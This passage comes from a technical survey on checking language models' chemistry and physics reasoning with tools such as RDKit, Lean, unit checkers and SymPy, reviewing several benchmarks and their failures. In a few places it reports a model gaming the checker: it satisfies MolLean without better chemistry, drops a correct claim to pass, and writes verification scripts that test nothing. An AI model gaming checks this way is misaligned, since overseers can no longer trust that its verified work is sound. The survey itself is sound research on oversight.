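The ester and acid patterns come from Daylight's *SMARTS Examples*. Both groups have a carbon with one double-bonded and one single-bonded oxygen. In an acid, the single-bonded oxygen carries a hydrogen (`H1`). In an ester, it carries none (`H0`) and is bonded to a second carbon. An amide has a nitrogen in place of the single-bonded oxygen. Aspirin contains no nitrogen, so the last claim is false.

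The verdict still depends on the pattern. The Schwaller Group's tutorial gives `C(=O)O` for carboxylic acids, which is fine for teaching but also matches aspirin's ester. A checker that used it would accept the false claim that aspirin has two carboxylic acid groups. Landrum's (2006) definition for RDKit, in *Functional Group Hierarchy*, avoids this by requiring a hydrogen or a negative charge on the oxygen. Daylight notes that its ester pattern also matches anhydrides, so a checker that used it would wrongly accept that acetic anhydride, a common ingredient in making aspirin, is an ester. Even a carbon count can be wrong, because the pattern `C` matches only carbons outside aromatic rings and so finds just three in aspirin.

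Sayle (2020) blames many poor patterns on authors who generalize from the few molecules they have seen. But a chemist can read a faulty pattern, see why it failed and correct it for every later check, which isn't possible with a language model's judgment.

Other claims depend on a convention, such as how to count rings. RDKit's documentation mentions cubane, whose eight carbons form a cube. A standard mathematical definition gives it five rings, but RDKit's default method uses a different definition that counts all six faces of the cube. A model that answers "five" may have counted correctly by the first definition.

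### How well models read molecules

Models get these facts wrong often enough for toolkit checks to be useful. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, all of which RDKit can answer or check exactly. Each one requires the model to count a feature, list the atoms that form it, or write a molecule that meets given constraints. The best of 38 open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 47.5%, though newer models probably do better.

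Listing the atoms is a stricter test than counting them, since a model can get a small count right by guessing. GPT-OSS 120B scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on listing, which suggests that most of its correct counts came from finding the right atoms. But the ten best models all did worse when Bartmann and colleagues rewrote the SMILES in an equivalent, less familiar form, so the models seem to rely partly on how the string is written.

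*MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models work with an explicit list of atoms and bonds, in which every atom keeps its own label. When this notation replaced SMILES, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at giving a molecule's formula rose from 58.0% to 90.0%. On the paper's tasks, accuracy with SMILES fell from 42% for moderately familiar molecules to 20% for novel ones, but with the explicit list it stayed between about 76% and 80%. Software can convert either notation into the other without loss, so the choice of notation affects the model much more than the checker.

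### Templates with fields to check

Guo and colleagues used templates to build ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark of 5,620 problems in 18 tasks. The tasks cover reading a molecule's structure, editing it, improving its properties and predicting reactions. In *Beyond Chemical QA*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already split chemistry problems into small operations for the first ChemCoTBench, but they mainly scored the results.

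To design the templates, Guo and colleagues collected free-form traces and had a language model summarize the recurring steps. Chemists then removed any step that was unimportant, varied too much or had no fixed rule to test it. Each remaining step has a name, a short rationale and a structured output, such as a count or a SMILES string. The checker reads only the structured output.

To decide whether two strings describe the same molecule, the model writes the canonical SMILES and formula of each, states whether the formulas match and whether the molecules are identical, and then answers "same" or "different".

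The benchmark scores three things, which Guo and colleagues call layers. The first is whether the final answer is correct. The second is whether the model filled in every step of the template and gave an answer consistent with the fields. The third is whether the chemistry in the fields is right, which involves two different kinds of test.

Most checks of the first kind need no reference trace. RDKit can compute a formula, count rings or confirm that atoms balance from what the model wrote. The exceptions are some of Guo and colleagues' checks for reaction tasks, which require the exact reaction type and therefore need a label from the benchmark.

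The other test compares the model's fields with a stored reference trace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given the correct answer and wrote candidate references, and Guo and colleagues kept those that passed the checks. This comparison can reject a valid alternative. For example, salicylic acid gives aspirin with either acetic anhydride or acetyl chloride. If the reference lists the anhydride, a model that proposes acetyl chloride fails even though its route works. Guo and colleagues accept that agreement with a reference doesn't show whether other reasoning is valid, and they don't use references when the task is to improve a molecule, where many answers are good.

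Three chemists also judged steps from 300 traces. The checker agreed with the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, and the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Disagreements were concentrated in tasks with several valid paths, such as working backward from a product to its ingredients.

### Correct answers with failing traces

The eight models tested on the benchmark filled in the templates almost perfectly, averaging at least 97% in every family of tasks, but many of the fields were wrong. The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the measures can differ. A trace counts in the last two columns only if it passes every check of that kind.

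| Task | Correct answers | Traces that pass the checks without a reference trace | Traces that agree with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same molecule or different | 90.7% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Add a group to a molecule | 69.3% | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| Substitute one group for another | 60.3% | 47.7% | 33.3% |
| Predict a reaction's product | 24.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| Rank three sets of conditions | 33.0% | 100.0% | 8.0% |

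The most striking gap, in the first row, overstates how bad the reasoning was, because the canonical SMILES that the model writes has to equal RDKit's output. A trace would fail even if the model rewrote both strings correctly in another consistent spelling, compared them and reached the right answer. The check therefore partly measures whether a model can reproduce RDKit's spelling rules without running RDKit. The all-or-nothing rule lowers the figure further, as it does when every step of a solution needs a proof.

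Other failures are clearly chemical. When models counted rings, their most common errors were in choosing the search pattern for the ring (67.0%) and giving the molecule's total number of rings (50.4%). When they added or removed a group, the most common error was in the number of rings before and after the edit.

In the molecule-improvement tasks, the weakest step was a yes-or-no claim about whether the edit had preserved the molecule's scaffold (its rings and the chains that link them). This claim failed 73.0% to 83.2% of the time, depending on the task type. Random answers would fail about half the time, so the models were probably biased, most likely toward claiming that the scaffold had survived.

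In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a small notation error changed the molecule. Qwen3.5 Plus had to replace a fluorine atom with a five-membered ring. It picked the right atom and the right ring but wrote the new ring with the digit 1, which was already in use for a ring opened earlier in the string, so the digits joined the wrong atoms. The string was still valid SMILES, but the checker rejected the trace because RDKit counted nine rings in the product and the model had declared seven.

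The ring check probably caught this by luck. In a connected molecule, the number of independent rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one. Reusing the digit moved some bonds but didn't change the number of bonds or atoms, so a strict count should still give seven. RDKit most likely counted nine because its default method adds alternative rings of equal size, as it does for cubane. A more reliable test would have the toolkit perform the requested edit and compare the resulting graph with the model's.

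The reference comparisons are also flawed. On four reaction tasks, no trace from any of the eight models agreed with its reference. Yet on one of these tasks, predicting the next elementary step of a reaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct product in 55.0% of cases. The matching rule is a more likely cause of the complete lack of agreement than all eight models failing in the same way.

### Checking each edit as the model works

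A template records a molecule's changes only as the model reports them, so the model has to keep track of every atom itself. *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) instead uses a program to track the atoms, storing the current molecule as a graph. The model changes the graph through a fixed set of commands, such as adding an atom, breaking a bond or attaching a group. The program checks each command against the current graph and applies it only if it passes.

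In one example, the model had to attach a benzene ring to a given molecule. It first chose a carbon that was already bonded to a bromine atom and could not form another bond, so the program rejected the edit and returned the reason. The model then chose a nitrogen, and the program accepted the edit and returned the new numbering of the atoms. The model's last two checks confirmed that the molecule had gained one benzene ring and remained similar to the original.

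The instructions for this interactive mode tell the model to keep its prose short because "a paragraph is a paragraph the kernel cannot check".

MolLean tests two kinds of claims about the current molecule. Code written in the proof assistant Lean checks the simple structural claims directly against the molecule's graph. These include the number of atoms, bonds or rings, the formula, and whether a common functional group is present. Li and Bian also proved in Lean that any molecule their validator accepts obeys the validator's rules on how many bonds each atom may have and which atoms connect.

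When Lean can't compute a value from the graph, MolLean gets it from RDKit or another outside program. One such value is QED, which scores how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. A model tasked with raising this score removed three atoms from a molecule, and all three edits passed. RDKit then calculated that QED had fallen from 0.674 to 0.573, so Lean rejected the claim that it had increased. In a revised trace, the model replaced a chlorine atom with an OH group, which raised the score to 0.767.

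Lean only compares two numbers here. The check depends on RDKit having calculated them correctly and for the right molecule. It also depends on ordinary Python code, which nobody has proved correct, to read the model's commands and pass the graph between programs. A "Lean-verified" claim about QED therefore has much weaker support than a Lean proof in mathematics.

### What MolLean gained over free-form reasoning

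Li and Bian tested the system on 8,800 problems from 12 tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B. In one mode, the model writes a complete trace and gets no feedback. In another, it may rewrite a rejected trace up to eight times. In the interactive mode, the system checks each command as the model issues it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the tasks.

| Task | Free-form reasoning | One trace, no feedback | Up to eight revisions | Interactive |
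|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a molecule with given atom counts | 42.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| Write a molecule with given functional groups | 25.6 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Add a group to a molecule | 55.8 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 35.0 | 23.6 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Propose ingredients for a product | 3.0 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
| Write a molecule from a description | 18.1 | 25.3 | 33.1 | 23.5 |

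When allowed revisions, the model beat free-form reasoning on all 12 tasks, but it had up to nine tries and got an error message after each rejection, while free-form reasoning got one try. In a fairer comparison, where the model wrote a single trace and got no feedback, it beat free-form reasoning on 11 tasks but was worse at predicting products.

The gains on counting and editing tasks are also easy to explain, because the checker's feedback nearly reveals whether the answer is right. When a model has to write a molecule with 25 carbons, the checker can test nearly the same condition as the final score. In one case the model proposed a chain of 27 carbons, the checker reported the miscount, and the model shortened the chain.

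The checker can't do that for a written description or a reaction. When the model proposed ingredients, the share of accepted traces rose from 57.4% to 88.2% between the second and eighth revisions, while correct answers rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%. The model learned to satisfy the checker within each problem without finding better chemistry, which the checker can't supply because it only rejects bad proposals. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, improved from 13.4% to 91.4% at adding a group but never proposed a correct set of ingredients in any mode.

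### Sound traces with wrong answers

For a trace to be sound in MolLean, the program must accept every operation and claim, and the final molecule must pass some closing checks. Li and Bian measured how often such traces still give a wrong answer. Their largest task uses 3,300 molecule descriptions from the ChEBI-20 test set. After revisions, the outcomes were:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
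|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 1,075 | 1,533 | 2,608 |
| No sound trace | 17 | 675 | 692 |
| Total | 1,092 | 2,208 | 3,300 |

Only 41.2% of the sound traces led to the correct molecule. Without a sound trace, the figure was 2.5%, so failing the check was strong evidence of a wrong answer. This is partly automatic, because a trace that doesn't end in a valid molecule fails the check and can't score as correct. By contrast, failing Feng and colleagues' logic checker was almost no evidence of a wrong answer on the tax questions.

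A sound trace can still lead to a wrong answer because the model chooses which claims to submit. One description was of a salt made from phenylhydrazine and hydrogen chloride. The model's first trace proposed the correct salt and claimed that it contained one chlorine atom. MolLean wrongly rejected the proposal because the salt's ions weren't connected to each other. The model then removed the chloride and the claim about chlorine, and MolLean accepted the new trace even though its answer was wrong.

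A sound trace may also contain very little reasoning, since the model can propose a whole molecule in a single command. When asked for "one amine group", it proposed methylamine and claimed one amine group, and the program accepted both steps. The answer is correct, but an auditor can't tell from the trace how the model arrived at it.

When the task was to write a molecule with given functional groups, 97.6% of traces were sound but only 41.8% of answers counted as correct. Li and Bian attribute the gap partly to claims that cover only some of the instruction and partly to how MolLean defines functional groups.

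### Questions the molecular graph cannot answer

A toolkit can confirm that a reaction equation balances, which is necessary but not sufficient for the reaction to happen. Balance can't show which way a reaction runs, because every balanced equation also balances in reverse. For example, salicylic acid and acetic acid together contain the same atoms as aspirin and water, so an equation that converts either pair into the other balances. In water, however, aspirin slowly breaks down into the two acids.

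Predictions of yields and conditions have the same problem. To check a predicted yield, ChemCoTBench-V2 requires a number between 0 and 100 that matches the final answer, and valid labels for the type of reaction and its ingredients. Predictions of 5% and 95% for the same reaction can therefore both pass.

When models ranked three sets of conditions by yield, 99.4% of their traces passed every check that needs no reference trace, but the models picked the best conditions in only 33.0% to 38.0% of cases, about as often as guessing would. One trace from DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the conditions in exactly the reverse of the experimental order. It passed because its three pairwise comparisons were consistent with one another, which is all a program can test without the experimental results.

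A plausible mechanism is also hard to tell from the real one. In one of Li and Bian's tasks, the model had to predict the product of a phenol and a compound with a carbon–chlorine bond. It first tried to attach the phenol's oxygen to that carbon while the chlorine was still in place. MolLean rejected this step because it would have given the carbon five bonds. The model then formed the carbon–oxygen bond and broke the carbon–chlorine bond in a single command, and MolLean accepted the trace, which had the correct product. Textbooks usually describe such reactions in two stages, in which the carbon's double bond to oxygen opens to make room and closes again as the chlorine leaves. MolLean's rules allow the one-step version because its start and end are both valid molecules. Chemists need experiments or detailed calculations to find out which path the atoms take.

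ChemCoTBench-V2 computes solubility with a fixed formula from a molecule's weight, its estimated preference for oil over water, and the number of hydrogen bonds it can form. If a claim that an edit improves solubility is accepted, that means only that the formula's result went up. Bartmann and colleagues left solubility, biological activity and reaction outcomes out of MolecularIQ because no program can compute them exactly from a molecule's graph.

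## Checking only types and units

Both sides of an equation must have the same units, and a sum can only combine quantities of the same kind, so a step that adds a distance to a time is wrong in any problem. This test applies to almost any step that contains a physical quantity. Like atom balance in chemistry, matching units are necessary but not sufficient for a step to be correct.

### The case for a cheap, incomplete test

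A proof assistant needs a full formal statement with all its premises, and Liu and colleagues' Lean system made about eight model queries per step. A unit checker needs only the units of the quantities in the step and then does a few small additions, so it can run on every equation in a trace. It can reject a step outright without a reference answer.

The test also requires very little knowledge of the subject. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, applies it to software for trading digital tokens. In one example, a programmer computes the price of token B by dividing the number of A tokens by the pool's "liquidity", which is the square root of A times B. The result has units of √(A/B), but the price of B should have units of A/B. An auditor can see this mismatch without knowing how the exchange works. The firm found a related bug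 in a real audit, where a function that expected an amount of an asset received a number of decimal places.

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, recommends checking dimensions and units while the model is writing, to reduce spurious reasoning. Such checks could remove some bad steps early, so that the more demanding methods run only on the steps that pass.

### Type judgments and dimension vectors

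A type is a label for the kind of thing an expression stands for, such as a whole number or a length. A type judgment is written Γ ⊢ e : T and means "given the declarations in Γ, the expression e has type T". A type checker derives these judgments from rules. With units as types, the main rules are:

```
if  Γ ⊢ a : u  and  Γ ⊢ b : u,  then  Γ ⊢ a + b : u
if  Γ ⊢ a : u  and  Γ ⊢ b : v,  then  Γ ⊢ a × b : u·v
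if  Γ ⊢ a : u  and  Γ ⊢ b : v,  then  Γ ⊢ a / b : u/v
```

The first rule uses the same letter *u* twice, so it applies only when both terms have the same unit. No rule gives a type to 3 meters + 2 seconds, so the checker rejects it.

A program can compare units by storing each one as a dimension vector, a list of exponents. In mechanics the vector has three entries, for mass, length and time. A length is (0, 1, 0), a speed is (0, 1, −1) and an acceleration is (0, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, dividing subtracts them, and taking a square root halves the entries. Other fields need entries for more dimensions, such as electric current or temperature.

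Suppose a trace has to give the period *T* of a pendulum of length *L* under gravitational acceleration *g*. The period is a time, so its vector is (0, 0, 1).

| Formula in the trace | Vector of the right side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2π√(*g*/*L*) | (0, 0, −1) | Rejected |
| *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) | (0, 0, 1) | Accepted |
| *T* = √(*L*/*g*) | (0, 0, 1) | Accepted |

The second formula is the textbook result for small swings. The third omits the factor 2π, so it gives a one-meter pendulum a period of 0.32 seconds instead of 2.0. The checker doesn't detect this error because 2π is a pure number with the vector (0, 0, 0), and omitting it leaves the formula's dimensions unchanged.

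For the pendulum, the check determines nearly everything in the formula except the constant. Suppose the formula is a constant times *L*ᵃ*g*ᵇ*m*ᶜ, where *m* is the mass of the bob. The mass entry must be 0, so *c* = 0. The length entry gives *a* + *b* = 0 and the time entry gives −2*b* = 1, so *b* = −½ and *a* = ½. A trace that puts the mass into this formula therefore fails the check.

Most problems leave more freedom than the pendulum. By the Buckingham theorem, the number of independent dimensionless combinations equals the number of quantities minus the rank of the matrix formed by their dimension vectors. The pendulum has four quantities and rank three, which leaves one combination, *gT*²/*L*. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that searches data for physical scaling laws. One of its problems concerns the flow speed in a generator that passes conducting fluid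 through a magnetic field. This problem has six input quantities and rank four, so two combinations remain, and any function of the two has acceptable dimensions. In another problem, on the drag of rough surfaces, six combinations remain, so a unit check on a formula for that drag would exclude very little.

### Errors that leave the units intact

| What is wrong | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
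| Numerical factor | Kinetic energy is ½*mv*² | Kinetic energy is *mv*² |
| Sign | A ball thrown upward has speed *u* − *gt* | It has speed *u* + *gt* |
| Dimensionless quantity | The pull along a slope is *mg* sin θ | The pull is *mg* cos θ |
| Quantity of the same kind | A circle's area is π times the radius squared | It is π times the diameter squared |
| Different quantity, same dimension | Force times lever arm is a torque | It is the energy used |

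Torque and energy have the same dimension vector, (1, 2, −2). A designer could give them separate types, but a force times a distance can be either one, so the checker would need information about what the distance refers to in the problem.

The check also cannot test a step that contains no equation. In the violin trace from the background section, the model inferred a lower frequency from a lower amplitude. Amplitude and frequency have different dimensions, but the model connected them only in words.

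### Unit checking in programming languages

Computer scientists have studied dimensions as types since the 1970s, according to *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025). In the 1990s, Andrew Kennedy extended the programming language ML with units, and his work led to the unit checker in F#, whose compiler rejects code with mismatched units. He also proved that a function that accepts a number in any unit and returns one in the same unit can only multiply it by a constant. Units likewise leave only a constant undetermined in the pendulum formula. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) extends CamFort, a checker for the scientific language Fortran, so that programmers need to label only a few variables. In the equation *x* = ½*at*² + *v*₀*t* + *x*₀, the programmer labels the acceleration, the initial speed and the position.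 Since *v*₀*t* must be in meters and *v*₀ is in meters per second, CamFort infers that *t* is in seconds. It also infers that *x*₀ is in meters.

These tools check units, which is stricter than checking dimensions. Danish and colleagues recall the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because ground software sent numbers in imperial instead of metric units. Imperial and metric units for the same quantity have the same dimensions, so comparing dimension vectors would not have revealed the error. While labeling part of a widely used weather model, Danish and colleagues found a conversion from grams to micrograms that multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

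Their tool also flagged a harmless formula in the same model. One term used a temperature change in kelvin and another used one in Celsius, but a change of one degree is the same on both scales. Other correct formulas rely on a convention, and a checker will reject them unless it accounts for that convention. Trail of Bits mentions trading pools that add up the numbers of two different tokens, which is reasonable only because the pool treats the tokens as equal in value. Similarly, physicists often set the speed of light to 1 and write *E* = *m*.

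### Typed programs for school arithmetic

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applied types to a language model's reasoning. A proof in Lean is a typed object, and Perrier argues that a faithful reasoning trace should likewise correspond to a well-typed program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question.

In the experiment, GPT-5 received school problems from GSM8K and wrote a short program for each, with a unit on every number. One problem asks how many raspberries a bush has if there are 6 clusters of 20 and another 67 scattered around. The program multiplies 6 by 20, adds 67 and gets 187, and every number has the unit "count". Addition and subtraction require identical units. Multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is forbidden. A checker adds each valid operation to a graph that links results to their inputs, and computes five measures:

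| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of steps that received a type and entered the graph |
| Evidence validity | Share of steps whose rule had suitable inputs |
| Unit validity | Share of arithmetic operations with consistent units |
| Path exists | Whether typed steps connect the question's numbers to the answer |
| Minimal path size | Number of steps in the shortest such connection |

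A run is one attempt at a problem. The relaxed gate accepts a run if a path exists and evidence validity is at least 30%. The strict gate requires a path, at least 80% for both evidence and unit validity, and consistent arithmetic. The system then picks the most common answer among the accepted runs, or gives no answer if there are none. Perrier reports these results for 199 questions:

| | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
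|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, accepted runs | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Correct answers, rejected runs | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| Questions with at least one accepted run | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| Questions answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |

The large gap between 87.2% and 40.9% comes from the relaxed gate, which ignores units. Only the strict gate checks them, and it adds other conditions too. Together, these added conditions rejected 72 runs that the relaxed gate had accepted, and more than half of those runs (40) had the correct answer.

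Perrier's main baseline is GPT-5 giving only an answer, which got 19.6% of the questions right. This is very low for grade-school problems, which much weaker models could already solve, and even the runs that the relaxed gate rejected were right twice as often. Perrier mentions that the model's outputs were often cut off, which may have lowered this score. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of all the typed runs before filtering, which works out at 63.5%. The counts are also puzzling, because the results cover 1,200 runs, but 199 questions with three runs each would give only 597.

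The unit rules are a poor version of dimensional algebra. Perrier's rule forbids dividing dollars by dollars per ticket, which is how to work out that someone with $12 can buy four tickets at $3 each. The rules also accept some wrong calculations. If the model had multiplied 6 by 67 and added 20 in the raspberry program, the units would still have passed, because the rules treat a count times a count as a count. A checker with separate units for clusters, fruit and fruit per cluster would have rejected the addition.

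In another of Perrier's examples, a man spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model labeled the 60 as a count instead of a dollar amount, so the checker marked 500 − 60 as invalid and the strict gate rejected a run with the correct answer. The subtraction is valid, so this is a false rejection caused by a labeling error in the translation, though Perrier presents it as the checker catching a meaningless subtraction.

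Perrier's larger claim is that a well-typed program certifies that the trace is faithful to the model's computation. The types don't certify even the arithmetic, since 6 + 7 = 14 has the same type as 6 + 7 = 13, so the strict gate needs a separate consistency test. As evidence of faithfulness, Perrier compared the programs with the model's prose reasoning and found that 43% matched fully and 38% partly. The model wrote both, so their agreement doesn't show how it reached the answer. Perrier concedes that the traces in the experiment don't necessarily drive the model.

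### Units in biomedical answers and in Lean

In medicine, a correct number with the wrong unit can be dangerous. *BioDimBench* (2026) tests for this with 500 generated problems on subjects such as doses and dilutions, and 3,000 candidate solutions. The wrong solutions contain five types of planted error: arithmetic, formula, conversion, wrong unit, and a wrong unit attached to a plausible number. Comparing only the final number with the known answer caught 60% of the wrong solutions, but missed the two types in which only the unit was wrong. Checking the unit as well caught all five types.

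The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because each planted error changed either the number or the unit, and the checker had the correct value of both. An auditor usually doesn't have the answer, and with unit rules alone would miss arithmetic errors and wrong formulas with the right dimensions. The benefit of a unit checker also depends heavily on how often real traces contain unit errors, which a test with planted errors can't measure.

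A unit check can also be part of a formal proof. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that gives Lean the seven base units of physics and types such as Length, Time and Speed. In one problem, a position is given as 3 m/s² times *t*² minus 2 m/s times *t*, and the task is to prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the initial speed −2 m/s. If a statement adds a length to a time, Lean rejects it before anyone attempts a proof. The library includes a cast, a command that makes Lean treat one combination of units as an equivalent one, such as acceleration times time as a speed. A proof can also strip the units and continue with plain numbers, but Lean then no longer checks the units.

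The benchmark accompanying this library shows that checking units is much easier than proving a result. All 200 of its problem statements compile, so their units are consistent. The best model in the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of them within sixteen attempts with the library, and 7.5% without it. Newer models would probably prove more.

### Assigning dimensions to words

The arithmetic on dimension vectors is simple and reliable, but someone first has to decide which vector belongs to each quantity in the text. Danish and colleagues note that labeling a program requires knowledge of the subject and of what the programmer intended. In a reasoning trace, a language model usually has to do the labeling.

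Cheng and colleagues measured how well models list the quantities in a problem and their dimensions. They took ten problems from fields such as fluid flow and laser processing and wrote a second version of each that replaced the name of one quantity with a description. Three small models each tried every version ten times, for 600 trials in all. A reviewer compared each list with records from a database of 247 physical quantities and could ask for one revision. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

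| Model | Original text, first try | Original text, after revision | Rephrased text, first try | Rephrased text, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 88 | 33 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79 | 97 | 85 | 97 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 99 | 96 | 98 |

Many errors came from ambiguous symbols and derived quantities. GPT-5 mini read η as magnetic diffusivity, which has dimensions of area per time, when it stood for electrical resistivity. GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. In another problem, two of the models got the dimensions of an integral wrong, in some cases because they left out the factor of length from integrating over a distance.

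GPT-5 mini's first-try rate is high, but the test problems had only about six quantities each and listed them explicitly, which a trace may not do. If errors are independent, the model would get every dimension right in about 88% of traces with twenty different quantities. One quantity with a wrong dimension vector can lead the checker to reject every correct equation that contains it. Larger models would presumably do better.

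The reviewer is a language model, GPT-5 mini, so in a third of the trials it reviewed the work of the same model. The database is more reliable than the model's memory, but the reviewer still has to choose which record fits the text. The reviewer also caused six trials to fail in the problem on rough surfaces. All the initial dimensions were correct, but the reviewer's corrections or the records it cited didn't pass a consistency check.

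This stage also takes away much of the savings in tokens and time. With GPT-5 mini, listing and reviewing the quantities of one problem took about 10,000 tokens and 74 seconds on average. An auditor does this once per problem and can then check any number of equations with little extra computation, provided that the trace doesn't introduce new quantities.

Inferring units from a few labels, as CamFort does, would leave a model with fewer words to interpret. In the example about spending, the label on the $500 would be enough to infer that the 60 is also in dollars. But the program can't use the same equation both to infer a unit and to test it. If the 60 had been a number of days, the program would still have inferred dollars and accepted the subtraction.

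## Recomputing the step with algebra systems and simulators

To recompute a step, a program takes the step's inputs, calculates the result independently and compares it with the result in the trace. This can catch errors that a unit checker misses. For example, a unit checker accepts a pendulum formula that lacks its factor of 2π, but a simulator exposes the error by timing the pendulum's swing. The usual tool for formulas is a computer algebra system, which differentiates, integrates and solves equations symbolically. SymPy, a free Python library, is a common choice.

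### Why an independent result is strong evidence

When Liu and colleagues' system failed to prove a step in Lean, the step remained undecided, but a recalculation that gives a different value usually refutes the step and supplies the correct value. Agreement supports the step, because a program working from the same inputs is very unlikely to produce a five-digit number that the model made up. The program may have its own faults, but it won't drop a factor while copying a line.

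Recomputation also works in subjects that are hard to formalize. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, point out that theoretical physicists calculate directly with concepts that they define less formally than mathematicians do. An auditor who can't state such a theory in Lean can still recompute an integral that appears in it. Other claims have no simple exact formula. For example, a physicist normally has to compute a ball's path through air numerically to find out how far it flies.

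### How a program tests whether two formulas are equal

Suppose someone throws a ball over level ground at speed *v* and angle *θ*. Without air resistance, it lands at a distance of *v*² sin 2*θ*/*g*. A trace might instead contain 2*v*² sin *θ* cos *θ*/*g*, which is the same formula in another form. An algebra system can confirm this by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference to zero.

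A program can always tell whether two polynomials are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying, because expanding and collecting terms gives each polynomial a single standard form. For formulas with sines, roots and logarithms, it tries various rewriting rules. If the result doesn't simplify to zero, either the formulas differ or the rules weren't good enough. Better rules can't remove this problem entirely. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether an expression built from functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value equals zero.

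The program can avoid most of the difficulty by putting random values into both formulas and comparing the results. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the formulas aren't equal. If they agree at ten random points, the formulas are almost certainly equal, although this is not a proof. For example, two different cubic polynomials in one variable agree at three points at most, so a random number is very unlikely to be one of them.

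The program should test the formula with numbers other than those in the problem. Suppose a trace leaves out the sine and gives the distance as *v*²/*g*. At 20 m/s and 45 degrees, this formula and the correct one both give 40.8 m, because the sine of twice the angle is 1. At 30 degrees, the correct formula gives 35.3 m and the wrong one still gives 40.8 m. *SymPyBench* allows this kind of test for final answers, with 15,000 university-level physics problems and code that recomputes each answer for any set of inputs.

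### Branches and domains

Some questions have several correct answers, and a program may return only one of them. For example, an object thrown at 20 m/s can hit a target 35.3 m away if the launch angle is 30 or 60 degrees. A script that solves for the angle with the arcsine function gets 30 degrees, because arcsine by convention returns the smaller of the two possible values. Unless the script also accounts for the second angle, the check would reject a trace that correctly gives 60 degrees.

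Two forms of a formula may also be equal only for some values of their variables. *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to complete an orbit to the orbit's size *a*. Physicists can write it with √(*a*³/*GM*) or with *a*√(*a*/*GM*). The two are equal for every planet's orbit, since *a* is positive. For negative *a*, they are imaginary numbers with opposite signs, so a program that sampled negative values would reject a correct step.

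Zhao and colleagues therefore draw most of their sample values from between 2 and 20. This prevents the false rejection but can hide errors in quantities that may be negative. A program that compares √(*v*²) and *v* only at positive values finds no difference, but for a ball falling at *v* = −14 m/s, √(*v*²) is +14 m/s. The equation doesn't specify which values each variable can take, so the algebra system needs that information from the problem.

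### A language model that writes SymPy scripts

Gao and colleagues built a verifier for TPBench, a set of 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology. They tested it on the 36 problems at difficulty levels 3 to 5, which range from graduate to research level. For each problem, a language model writes 50 solutions. A program evaluates the final formulas at five test inputs and keeps one solution from each group with identical results.

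The same language model then grades the solutions. It splits a solution into steps, writes a SymPy script for each calculation, runs the script and compares the output with the step. If a script crashes, the model rewrites it. Finally, it scores the whole solution 0 or 1. It grades each solution ten times, and the one with the highest average score is selected. When several are nearly tied, the model compares them in pairs.

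Only the computation SymPy does when a script runs is symbolic. The model decides what counts as a step, what the script should compute, whether the output matches and how much an error matters. On levels 4 and 5, it made an average of 8.2 checks per solution, and 83% of them ran a script. The other 1.4 per solution relied only on the model's judgment.

In one of Gao and colleagues' case studies, SymPy caught an error in an integral. The problem is about how the density of galaxy-forming clumps of dark matter responds to the density of the matter around them. The solution integrates *X* times a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, from a lower limit *ν* to infinity, and gives the result as *σ*²/√(2π) times an exponential. SymPy got *σ*/√(2π) times the same exponential, so the solution had an extra factor of *σ*. A unit checker would have missed this, because *σ* is a pure number here.

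A script can also run without testing anything. For the last simplification in the same solution, the model typed the simplified numerator and denominator into the script by hand, so SymPy could not have found a mistake in them. The printed solution also contains erfc where the script has erf, which is a different function, yet the model marked the step as correct. The mismatch may only be a misprint in the paper.

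The check in the other case study, on particle production in the early universe, is worse. The solution had to evaluate an integral with a complex endpoint. The model typed in a value for this integral and used SymPy only to take the imaginary part. It concluded that the solution's expression was missing the size of the universe at the end of inflation from its denominator. Doing the integral by hand with the solution's own inputs gives an imaginary part of π*m*/(2*H*), where *m* is the particle's mass and *H* the expansion rate. That result doesn't contain the supposedly missing factor, so the model's corrected value was wrong too. The solution was wrong, but not for the reason the model gave. Gao and colleagues call this verification less convincing and note that the model sometimes reasons in a script's comments instead of writing code that runs.

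### Results on TPBench

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the "model judge" column, the language model only labels each whole solution as correct or incorrect. The last column shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of the 50 solutions was correct.

| Model and level | Single attempt | Model judge | Most common answer | SymPy verifier | Any of 50 correct |
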